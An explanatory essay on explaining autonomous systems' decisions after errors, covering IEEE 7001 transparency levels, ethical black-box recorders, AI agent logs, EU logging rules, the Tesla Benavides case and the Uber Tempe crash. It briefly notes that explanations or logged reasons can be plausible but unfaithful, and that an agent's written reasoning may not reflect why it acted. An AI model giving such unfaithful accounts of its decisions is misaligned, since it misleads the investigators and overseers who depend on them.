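# Explaining an autonomous system's decisions after an error, and the IEEE principle that transparency builds trust

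## What the IEEE principle says and how its standard tests for it

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, transparency is the principle that people should be able to find out how and why a system acted as it did. It is one of the most common principles in the field. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines. One of the more detailed versions comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards. IEEE set out the principle in 2016, revised it in 2019 and approved a standard for testing it, IEEE 7001, in 2021. The standard covers autonomous systems, meaning systems that make decisions themselves in response to input, with varying degrees of human intervention. These include care robots, driverless cars, chatbots, and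 programs that recommend a loan or suggest a diagnosis.

The principle matters most when a system gets something wrong. Suppose an elderly woman has a care robot in her flat, and one of its jobs is to call for help if she falls. One night she falls in the hallway, but the robot stays on its charging dock and doesn't call. A neighbour finds her in the morning. Her family will ask why the robot didn't call for help, and so will the maker, the insurer and perhaps a court.

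At least three explanations fit these facts. The robot's camera may have failed, so that no image of the hallway reached the software. Every part may have worked, but the software mistook a woman lying on a rug for a heap of laundry. Or the software may have recognised the fall but followed a setting that blocked calls between ten at night and six in the morning, which the care provider had chosen after too many false alarms. All three are errors, because an error is an action or output that departs from what the system should have done, whether or not any part failed.

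Each story requires different evidence. A record of the sensor readings is enough to reveal a dead camera. To show that the software misread the rug, an investigator needs the image, the conclusion the software drew from it, and the grounds for that conclusion, which are hard to recover if the software learned from examples instead of following written rules. In the case of the ban on night calls, an engineer who examined only the hardware and the image software would find no fault, because the ban is in a settings file and came from a decision people made months earlier.

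### The principle in 2016 and in 2019

In 2016 the IEEE Standards Association started a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Its main product was a series of reports called Ethically Aligned Design, to which more than 700 experts contributed, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The reports are not binding. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, a 2018 paper, describes the series, then in its second iteration, as a discussion document, and the 2019 edition states that its contents do not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position.

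Transparency is the third of the four principles in IEEE's *General Principles*, a chapter of the 2016 version. The committee behind the chapter called a system transparent if it is possible to discover how and why the system made a particular decision. It then explained why transparency matters to each group of stakeholders. For users, transparency "builds trust in the system" because it gives them a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why. Those who validate and certify systems need to scrutinise their internal processes, and accident investigators need to understand the internal process that led to an accident. Judges, juries, lawyers and expert witnesses need transparency to inform evidence and decisions, and society needs some of it if the public is to have confidence in disruptive technologies such as driverless cars.

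Under its first principle, human benefit, the same committee also said that it must always be possible to discover the root cause when a system causes harm. This demand goes further than the one about the internal process, because the root cause can lie outside the system. An investigator who understands everything that happened inside the care robot will find the line in the settings that blocked the call, but the root cause is the care provider's choice to write that line.

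The first edition proper of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* followed in 2019. The fifth of its eight general principles, on page 27, is that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable". The committee thus moved the word "always" into the transparency principle itself. It also acknowledged limits that are hard to reconcile with that word. The behaviour of a non-deterministic system, which may respond differently to the same input, may defy simple explanation. Transparency may also take up a significant portion of a system's development resources. Under the eighth principle, competence, the committee warned that systems based on machine learning might not leave a clear record of the steps that led to their current state. By the committee's own account, then, decisions were not always discoverable in the systems of 2019, so "always" makes sense as a demand that designers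 build systems whose decisions leave a trace.

Both versions end by recommending new standards with measurable, testable levels of transparency. They give the same examples of what such a standard might require: a "why-did-you-do-that" button on a care robot for its users, the algorithms and the evidence of their verification for certifiers, and secure storage of sensor and internal data, like an aircraft's flight data recorder, for accident investigators.

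### Transparency, trust and accountability

The phrase "discover how and why" is too loose to test against. Winfield and colleagues, who include the chair of the working group that wrote IEEE 7001, report that the group wrote its own definition of transparency for the standard because scholars and policy bodies all defined the term differently. The group also doubted that any ethical value could have a universally accepted definition. In IEEE 7001, transparency is the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that the recipient can understand.

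Transferring information requires more than making it discoverable. If the care robot keeps a complete log and the maker locks it away, one could still argue that the cause of the silence is discoverable, but no one has received any information. The definition also covers information from the designers, including records of development decisions, where a bad instruction is likely to show. Honesty, as Winfield and colleagues explain it, excludes anything false or deceptive. The information must be in a form its recipient can understand, so ten thousand lines of sensor readings that an engineer would welcome do not make the robot transparent to the woman's daughter.

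The standard defines explainability more narrowly than most other writing does, as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and the way it decides. This makes it the part of transparency that concerns non-experts. In explainable AI, the research field that develops methods for making learned models understandable, the word also covers explanations for engineers. Interpretability, which the 2019 text places under transparency together with explainability and traceability, is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns its inputs into outputs. A neural network is harder to follow than a short list of written rules, even if an engineer can inspect every number in it. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether something counts as transparent when we can look at all its parts and still not understand the behaviour that emerges from them.

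Engineers therefore often use post-hoc explanations for such models, which are accounts of an output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. An unfaithful one may sound just as plausible, and the person who hears it may be unable to tell the difference.

Trust is the willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake and its behaviour is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for the task. People can trust a system more or less than its fitness warrants. The woman may rely on a robot that cannot see the hallway, and her neighbour may refuse one that would have called an ambulance within seconds. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. According to *Interrogating the Black Box* (2021), transparency helps with this because more information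 about a system lets its users form a more accurate mental model of it and adjust their expectations, which should reduce both misuse and disuse.

IEEE changed its wording on trust between the 2016 and 2019 versions. The 2019 entry for users says only that they need to know what the system is doing and why, and no longer claims that this builds their trust. The entry for the public says that transparency serves to build confidence in the technology, and the 2016 text also mentioned public confidence. The committee gave no reason for cutting the claim about users' trust. The cut may have been a matter of editing, since the committee shortened the other entries as well (the investigator's now reads only "if accidents occur"). Under the fourth principle in the 2019 edition, effectiveness, IEEE states that people will not trust these systems unless someone can show that they are effective in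 use. That claim ties trust to evidence of performance, whereas the 2016 claim about users tied it to an understanding of what the system is doing.

The later texts also differ from one another. Winfield and colleagues write that transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence" in users, and they list over-confidence among the standard's unsolved problems. In the published standard, IEEE presents transparency as a way to adjust expectations and thereby build confidence. IEEE's article introducing the standard to a wider readership makes a much stronger claim, that once society is assured that designs are transparent, "greater overall trust in their use will result". In the technical texts, then, transparency is meant to calibrate confidence as well as build it, while the publicity repeats the unqualified prediction of 2016.

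Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The care robot's maker and the care provider are such actors, but the robot is not. In 2019, IEEE made accountability a separate principle, calling for an "unambiguous rationale" for a system's decisions, and added that neither full nor partial accountability is possible without transparency.

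### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

IEEE authorised work on the standard in December 2016. Its drafters faced the objection that transparency, unlike energy consumption, is not a measurable physical quantity, so they defined a series of thresholds. They distinguished five groups of stakeholders: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most achievable. Each level describes a property in plain words, and an assessor only determines whether the system demonstrably has it.

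The table gives the levels for the two groups that matter most after an error. The definitions come from Winfield and colleagues, who shortened the wording of the 2021 draft and limited it to robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on the robot's behaviour in different circumstances | A device that records and replays the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
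| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with an answer in text or speech | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions in the log |
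| 5 | No definition | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users. A robot at level 4 for investigators also has everything from the levels below, while a designer may offer users the simulation instead of the manual. The devices in the right-hand column are event data recorders, which store time-stamped inputs, internal states and actions for later investigation.

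The investigators' levels separate the three stories about the fall in the hallway one by one. A level 1 recording shows the woman on the floor and the robot on its dock, which the family already knew. The level 2 log shows whether the camera was sending images, and so whether a part had failed. At level 3 the log includes the decision: "no fall" points to a misjudgement, and "fall, no call" points to an instruction. Level 4 adds the reason. For the blocked call, this is close to a full answer, because the log would include the rule about calling hours. For the misread rug, the logged reason may be only that the image software classified the shape as laundry, and the investigator would still have to find out why it did.

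The users' functions also have gaps. In the abbreviated wording, the "why" function explains the robot's previous action, and a robot that wrongly stays on its dock has taken no action to ask about. The "what if" function could have helped before the accident. One of the questions that Winfield and colleagues imagine for it is "what would you do if I fell down?", and the woman would have learned from a correct answer that the robot would do nothing at night. The same question would not protect her against a misjudgement, because the robot would have answered that it would call for help, and its designers would have believed so too.

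The requirements for the remaining groups mostly concern documents and conduct. At level 1 for the public, a system must identify itself as autonomous, and higher levels require warnings and information about the data it collects on bystanders. Certifiers need evidence that the maker has verified the system (checked that it works correctly) and validated it (checked that it is the right system for the purpose). At higher levels they may also need the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers can use the maker's quality certificates, an ethical risk assessment (a structured search for ethical harms a product might do) and, at level 4, complete audit trails. An audit trail would offer the best chance of finding the decision about the calling hours, if the company that made that decision kept one.

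The drafters argued over how much of this should be raw record and how much should be explanation. Some doubted that an explanation was desirable at all, because it gives the reader the system's interpretation of the event, which may contain biases or mistakes. The standard as they drafted it includes both logs for investigators and explanations for users.

They also had to decide whether the levels should describe good practice or run ahead of it, and they chose a mixture. Level 1 requires what one would expect in a well-designed system of the day or could easily add to it, and the higher levels are progressively harder to meet. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that some of them call for techniques that were not yet ready for use, namely answering "why" and "what if" questions and the more demanding forms of verification for systems that learn. They made that judgement in 2021, before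 chatbots built on large language models made fluent answers to such questions easy to produce. But fluent answers don't necessarily meet the standard's definition of transparency, which requires honest information about causes. The test for level 3 checks only whether the function is there, so an assessor can quickly confirm that a robot answers when asked why, even though confirming that the answer is faithful is still a research problem.

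A related limit is that the levels describe features of a product and its paperwork, and applying them doesn't require checking whether users understand the system better. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) instead offers a questionnaire scale for how transparent people perceive a robot's behaviour to be, the first of its kind to its authors' knowledge. A robot could do well on either measure and badly on the other. The paper also reports that researchers don't agree on a definition of transparency or on reliable ways to measure it.

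The draft's compliance rule is lenient, since a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. The care robot would therefore comply if it came with an adequate manual, even if it had no recorder and gave the investigator of the fall no information. Winfield and colleagues wrote that simply stating that a system is compliant would be misleading. An assessment should instead list the system's level for every group. Whether those levels are adequate depends on the harm the system could do, and they advise designers to use an ethical risk assessment to decide. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than a music recommender, for example.

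### A robot teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

The paper demonstrates the procedure on a fictional toy bear called RoboTED. The bear has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, and can shuffle and crawl. It talks to children through speech recognition and a chatbot that run on remote servers. In an earlier ethical risk assessment, Alan Winfield, the paper's first author, and a co-author found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared, that children and parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might gain access to it. They also found that the bear kept no log of events, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. They recommended adding a recorder, and the transparency assessment assumes that the maker did so.

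The bear's results are modest. For users, it reaches levels 1 and 2 with a manual for parents that covers the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust, and an interactive online guide for parents and children. For the public, it reaches level 1 because it says it is a robot when it powers up or wakes. It reaches level 2 for certifiers through a toy safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation, for investigators through the log, and for lawyers through the risk assessment.

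We can partly predict from those numbers what would happen after an error. If a child tripped over the bear, the log would show where the motors had been moving it and what the sensors had registered, which would probably be enough. The log would help much less if the bear said something that frightened the child. An investigator might learn what the bear had heard and said, but level 2 requires no record of decisions or reasons, and the software that chose the words runs on a server outside the toy. Parents could not get an explanation from the bear either, since it has no "why" function. The bear would have scored 0 for investigators without the recorder, but it would still have complied with the draft because of its manual. More explanation would also have a drawback, since Winfield and colleagues note that some explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns the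 toy.

In a second example, a fictional company called nextVac chooses its levels before it designs anything. It wants to build vacuum robots for hospitals and care homes, and opts for levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also writes down why it goes no higher, explaining that logged reasons and analysis tools seem unnecessary for a machine that has few behaviours and does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see particular value in this because it forces designers to justify the transparency they leave out. Level 3 for investigators is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires a log that conforms to an existing open or industry standard, and the paper says elsewhere that no such standard yet existed for robots in general, although one did for cars.

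### The published standard and its use

The draft became a standard soon after the paper appeared. According to IEEE (2022), its board approved IEEE 7001 on 8 December 2021 and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022; it is free to obtain. The scope and purpose in IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) match the paper's account on the main points. IEEE describes testable levels with requirements for each, doesn't advise designers on how to meet them, and includes systems that use machine learning, along with their training data. The table above shortens the draft's levels, and the final wording may differ in detail.

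IEEE has not revised the standard since. A catalogue copy from August 2026 lists it as active and most current, and the American National Standards Institute's web store showed no amendments or corrections to IEEE (2021) in June 2026. IEEE makes a standard inactive if it has not been revised within ten years, so this one has until about the end of 2031. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for offshoots with more precise rules for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, and had said these would be one sign of success, but IEEE lists no active project for the working group. IEEE also runs a separate certification programme, CertifAIEd, whose transparency criteria (IEEE, 2022) have up to three levels of their own, which do not correspond to the levels in the standard.

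There is little evidence that companies have assessed real products against the standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and in January 2026 its entry for the IEEE (2021) standard had no use cases. This is weak evidence that companies ignore the standard, because the catalogue relies on users to volunteer their experience, and a maker may well assess its robots without telling anyone.

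IEEE 7001 has been used in research. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 146 people shopped in a mock hardware store with a humanlike robot as the sales assistant. The researchers compared several versions of the encounter while a wristband recorded the participants' bodily reactions. For the version they called "transparency", they put up additional explanatory signs in accordance with IEEE 7001. The robot made few decisions itself, because a hidden operator watched on video and chose its lines from a prepared set.

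## Recording what the system sensed, decided and did

After an accident, an investigator depends on what the system stored at the time. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that the recorder would be critical to finding out why and how a robot caused an accident, and therefore who is responsible. They called the box "ethical" because, in their view, it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one.

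The first aircraft recorders, introduced for larger aircraft in 1958, stored little more than navigation data and the movements of the controls. Modern ones record over 1,000 parameters, including the autopilot's settings.

### The draft standard for social robots

Five years after the proposal, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) and invited comments on it. By then the project had tested several model recorders, including one for the small e-puck robot and one for the MIRO robot, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft covers social robots, which are service robots designed to interact with people. It specifies software that runs inside the robot's controller or as a separate program connected to it.

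The software keeps three types of record. The first describes the robot and lists its maker and the contact details of the person responsible for it. The second is an inventory with the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third holds operational data and takes up most of the space. Every record is plain text with a date, a time to the millisecond and a checksum, a number computed from the record's contents that no longer matches if the contents change.

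The operational records have fields for the position the controller set for each motor and the position the motor reached. Other fields hold battery level, touch and infrared sensor readings, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands and the robot's replies. Each decision is recorded as a four-digit code with an optional reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot logs code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected" as it turns left.

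Every operational field in the draft is optional except the record's size, timestamps and checksum, so a recorder could conform without storing any decisions. The maker or operator also chooses what each decision code means, so an investigator who has the log but not the list of codes would learn little from a code such as "0020".

By default, the recorder saves motor and short-range sensor values about every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever a user gives one. The draft sets no retention period. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest, and the draft makes no exception for accidents. The draft's sample image is 307,200 bytes, and the format doubles that by storing images as text. At one image every ten seconds, that is about 5.3 gigabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold roughly six days. If a family took a week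 to ask what had happened, the robot would already have overwritten its records of the event, unless someone had switched it off or copied the data.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would like the recorder to support a "why did you just do that?" function, but they note that the robot would have to read its own recorder to answer, which would break this one-way rule.

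The draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which is good at revealing accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because someone who altered a record could compute a new checksum to match.

### Ten seconds in a hallway

An invented example shows how much depends on the optional fields. One afternoon the care robot is carrying a glass of water down the hallway when the woman steps out of the bathroom in a long dressing gown. The robot drives into her. A recorder that stores only inputs and actions, at the draft's default intervals, might contain this:

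| Time | Distance to object ahead | Speed demanded | Actual speed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02:10 | 4.0 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | |
| 15:02:12 | 3.2 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | |
| 15:02:14 | 2.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | |
| 15:02:15 | | | | Camera image stored |
| 15:02:16 | 1.6 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | |
| 15:02:18 | 0.8 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | |
| 15:02:20 | 0.0 m | 0.0 m/s | 0.0 m/s | Bumper pressed |

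This rules out several faults. The distance sensor was working, because it detected something four metres away and tracked it until contact. The brakes didn't fail either, since the controller didn't demand a lower speed until the bumper touched her. The image confirms that the object was the woman. But the table doesn't show why the controller kept going. It may have ignored the distance sensor, misjudged what was in front of it, or followed a rule that someone had set badly.

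The same ten seconds with decisions and reasons would look like this:

| Time | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15:02:10 | Continue | No object within 3 m |
| 15:02:12 | Continue | No object within 3 m |
| 15:02:14 to 15:02:18 | Continue | Object is a curtain; robot may push curtains aside |
| 15:02:20 | Stop | Bumper pressed |

The investigator now knows that the image software misclassified the dressing gown as a curtain, and that a rule allowed the robot to drive through curtains. The log still doesn't show why the software made that error, or whether the people who approved the rule considered what would happen if the software was wrong.

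Even the fuller log has two-second gaps, in which the robot travels 80 centimetres. If the software briefly recognised a person at 15:02:17 and then went back to "curtain", neither version of the log would show it.

### Rules, neural networks and the reason field

The entry for 15:02:14 contains a rule and a judgement, and logging one is very different from logging the other. A programmer wrote the rule, and the controller has to look it up to apply it. The controller can therefore copy the rule into the log with no extra effort, and the logged rule is the one that produced the decision.

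This also works for more elaborate rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that has a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other software marks which principles each possible action would violate, and the controller picks the least unethical action according to the ranking. A log of the marks and the ranking would fully explain the choice, but it wouldn't explain the marks, which come from outside the controller. The paper notes that any system of this type that works in the real world must somehow turn continuous sensor values into discrete statements before it can reason about them. "The object is a curtain" is one of those statements.

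In a modern robot, a neural network usually makes that judgement. It multiplies the image's brightness values by weights, adds up the results and repeats similar arithmetic through many layers to produce a score for each label. The network learns the weights from training examples, so no programmer chooses them individually. An engineer can store every intermediate number, and there may be millions for a single image. But nobody assigned any of them a meaning such as "long vertical folds", so the robot has no such explanation to copy into the reason field. Logging "curtain 0.71, person 0.22" is useful, but it doesn't show what in the image produced those scores.

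A more practical approach is to store the image, the scores and the exact version of the network so that engineers can repeat the calculation. The draft's default timing is poorly suited to this. In the invented log, the robot first classified the object as a curtain at 15:02:14 but saved an image at 15:02:15, so the saved image is probably not the one it classified. A recorder for a robot that relies on a network should save the image whenever the network's classification changes.

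The reason field accepts any text, so a maker could make things worse by having a second program write a plausible but unfaithful reason for every decision. The log would still conform to the draft.

### Cars and software agents

Outside aviation, most recorders of this kind are in road vehicles. IEEE published a standard for them, IEEE 1616, in 2004 and revised it in 2021. A car's event data recorder typically saves a few seconds of data around a collision, such as speed, braking and whether the occupants wore seat belts. It was designed for cars in which a person made all the decisions, and its data shows little about what driving software perceived.

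A software agent is a program that uses a language model to do tasks by calling other programs, or tools. Suppose a care company uses an agent to manage its visits. An employee wants Thursday's visit cancelled, but the agent cancels Tuesday's. A useful log would contain the prompts (the instructions and other text the model received), each tool call and its response, the agent's outputs and the model version. An investigator could then see whether the employee's instruction was ambiguous, the calendar returned the wrong entry, or the agent picked the wrong entry from a correct list.

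An AI agent's log can be more complete than a robot's, because everything the agent receives is already digital, while a robot has to sample a continuous world. The log must record the tools' responses word for word, since the data behind them, such as a calendar, may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The model version matters because the supplier may replace the model, and then nobody can test how the old one would have responded. Even the same version may give a different result when rerun, since a language model's output is usually partly random. The log can also include the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts, although this text is not always a reliable guide to why it acted.

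Keeping the right records is harder for agents than for cars. A car's recorder can save the data from around a collision and discard almost everything else. There is no comparable event when an agent deletes the wrong calendar entry, and the company may not notice the error until a customer complains that nobody came.

### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which the system poses a risk, and help the maker and the user to monitor how it performs. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those must log the period of each use, the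 database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The makers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant, and Article 12 does not explicitly require them to log the reasons for a system's decisions.

Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the organisation that uses the system to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That is far longer than the six days in the memory-card example. Six months of images at the draft standard's rate would fill almost a terabyte, but the Act doesn't generally require images.

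None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

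The Act also doesn't specify a format for logs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been working on a general standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Without a common format, an investigator has to learn each maker's system from scratch, often with the maker's help.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

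A Florida lawsuit shows what can go wrong even when a detailed record exists. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo and, by his own account, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

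Tesla's cars keep a much richer record than an ordinary event data recorder. After a crash, the car's computer compiles a "snapshot" of its data and sends it to Tesla, where engineers can turn it into a video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened when Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who were suing Tesla, asked for the crash data from May 2023 onward. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. It searched its index for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found no match, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

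In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the complete snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that it had held the data since before the lawsuit began.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes some of the evidence. The car automatically marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, which was standard practice. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician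 told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.

Tesla maintained that it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything, and she refused to punish the company by deciding the case against it. But she found a "negligent failure" to locate the evidence in time, and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for recovering and testing it.

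The reconstructed video shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds, so a recorder that sampled every two seconds could have missed both detections. The video didn't settle who was at fault. Smith argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

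In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is uncertain how much the data dispute contributed to the verdict. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had spent much of the trial alleging a cover-up that the court had not found. The company argued that its handling of data after the crash was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. It also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. That is one expert's opinion of the jury's reasoning, but it helps Tesla argue that the evidence was prejudicial. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

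Tesla appealed. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to leave the verdict in place (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, for the legal news service Law360). In November Tesla again urged the court to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

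Whatever the appeals court decides, the way the car stored its data had a weakness. The car marked its own copy for deletion after the upload, which left the only readily usable copy with the company that would later be sued. An honest indexing mistake at the company kept the record out of the case for well over a year. The plaintiffs first asked for the data four years after the crash. A log kept for only six months, the minimum the EU requires, could have been deleted years before that.

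### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The privacy objection is serious for a robot in someone's home. The most useful item in the hallway log is a photograph of an elderly woman in her dressing gown, and a recorder that follows the draft's timing would take more than 8,000 images a day. The draft has no rules on who may look at them. Overwriting old images helps, as does keeping the data on the robot instead of a company's server. A maker could also save images only around a trigger such as a pressed bumper, as car recorders do with their data, but that trigger would have missed the night the woman fell and the robot stayed on its dock. Investigators can explain some errors only if the robot also records ordinary moments, and the people it records should have a say in whether that is worth the loss of privacy.

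Cost is a weaker objection, at least for simple robots. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes the black box as a conceptually very simple data logger, and he started building one after about twenty years without serious coding. The draft also describes plans for a free library of model implementations. Storage costs more for a system with many cameras, and finding and interpreting the data can cost even more. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs needed lawyers, forensic experts and a hacker who specialised in Tesla's computers.

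Makers may also object that a detailed log reveals how their software works. This objection has some merit for logged reasons but very little for sensor readings and motor commands, which describe what happened in someone's hallway or on a public road. Even where it is fair, it justifies restricting access to investigators and courts, who can keep the material confidential, but not letting the maker decide who sees it. The hacker who recovered the Benavides snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls on crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed in the same way today.

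## Reconstructing a decision after an accident

Even with a complete log, investigators can't explain an accident until they work out which of the recorded events mattered. Other industries developed methods for this long before autonomous systems existed. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) traces the first national air accident agency to 1915 and names three questions that investigators try to answer: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again.

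Investigators usually secure the record, build a timeline from it, list the possible causes, test each one by asking what would have happened without it, and trace the causes back to decisions about design and organisation. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, advise against starting the analysis before collecting all the facts. They also point out that crash investigators look for a "probable cause", not the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal prosecution requires.

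### The record of the Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

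The investigators had records from several sources. Uber gave them its software's data for the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. It also gave them the video from its cameras, one of which faced the driver. Volvo's own modules had stored data for 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The police obtained records from the companies behind the video apps on the driver's phone.

With so many sources, investigators could check one against another. The driver told them she had put her personal phone in her purse before the trip and had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. The camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive and repeatedly looking down there. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme.

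The Volvo data matched Uber's on the car's movements, but the NTSB couldn't use it to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman. The NTSB depended on data and a playback from Uber, the company it was investigating, for that. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division also belonged to the group that examined the automation, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It is hard for investigators to avoid some dependence of this kind on the company.

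### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted where the object would go from the typical goal of its class and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane.

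Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
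| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking from left to right across the road, and her positions over those four seconds formed a line leading into the car's lane. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and it treated an object with no history as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would follow the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction included a collision, so the car continued at about 44 miles per hour.

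The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, because Uber had designed it to assign goals only to pedestrians near crosswalks. It could still have predicted her path from her speed and direction, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. None of this was a malfunction, and the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

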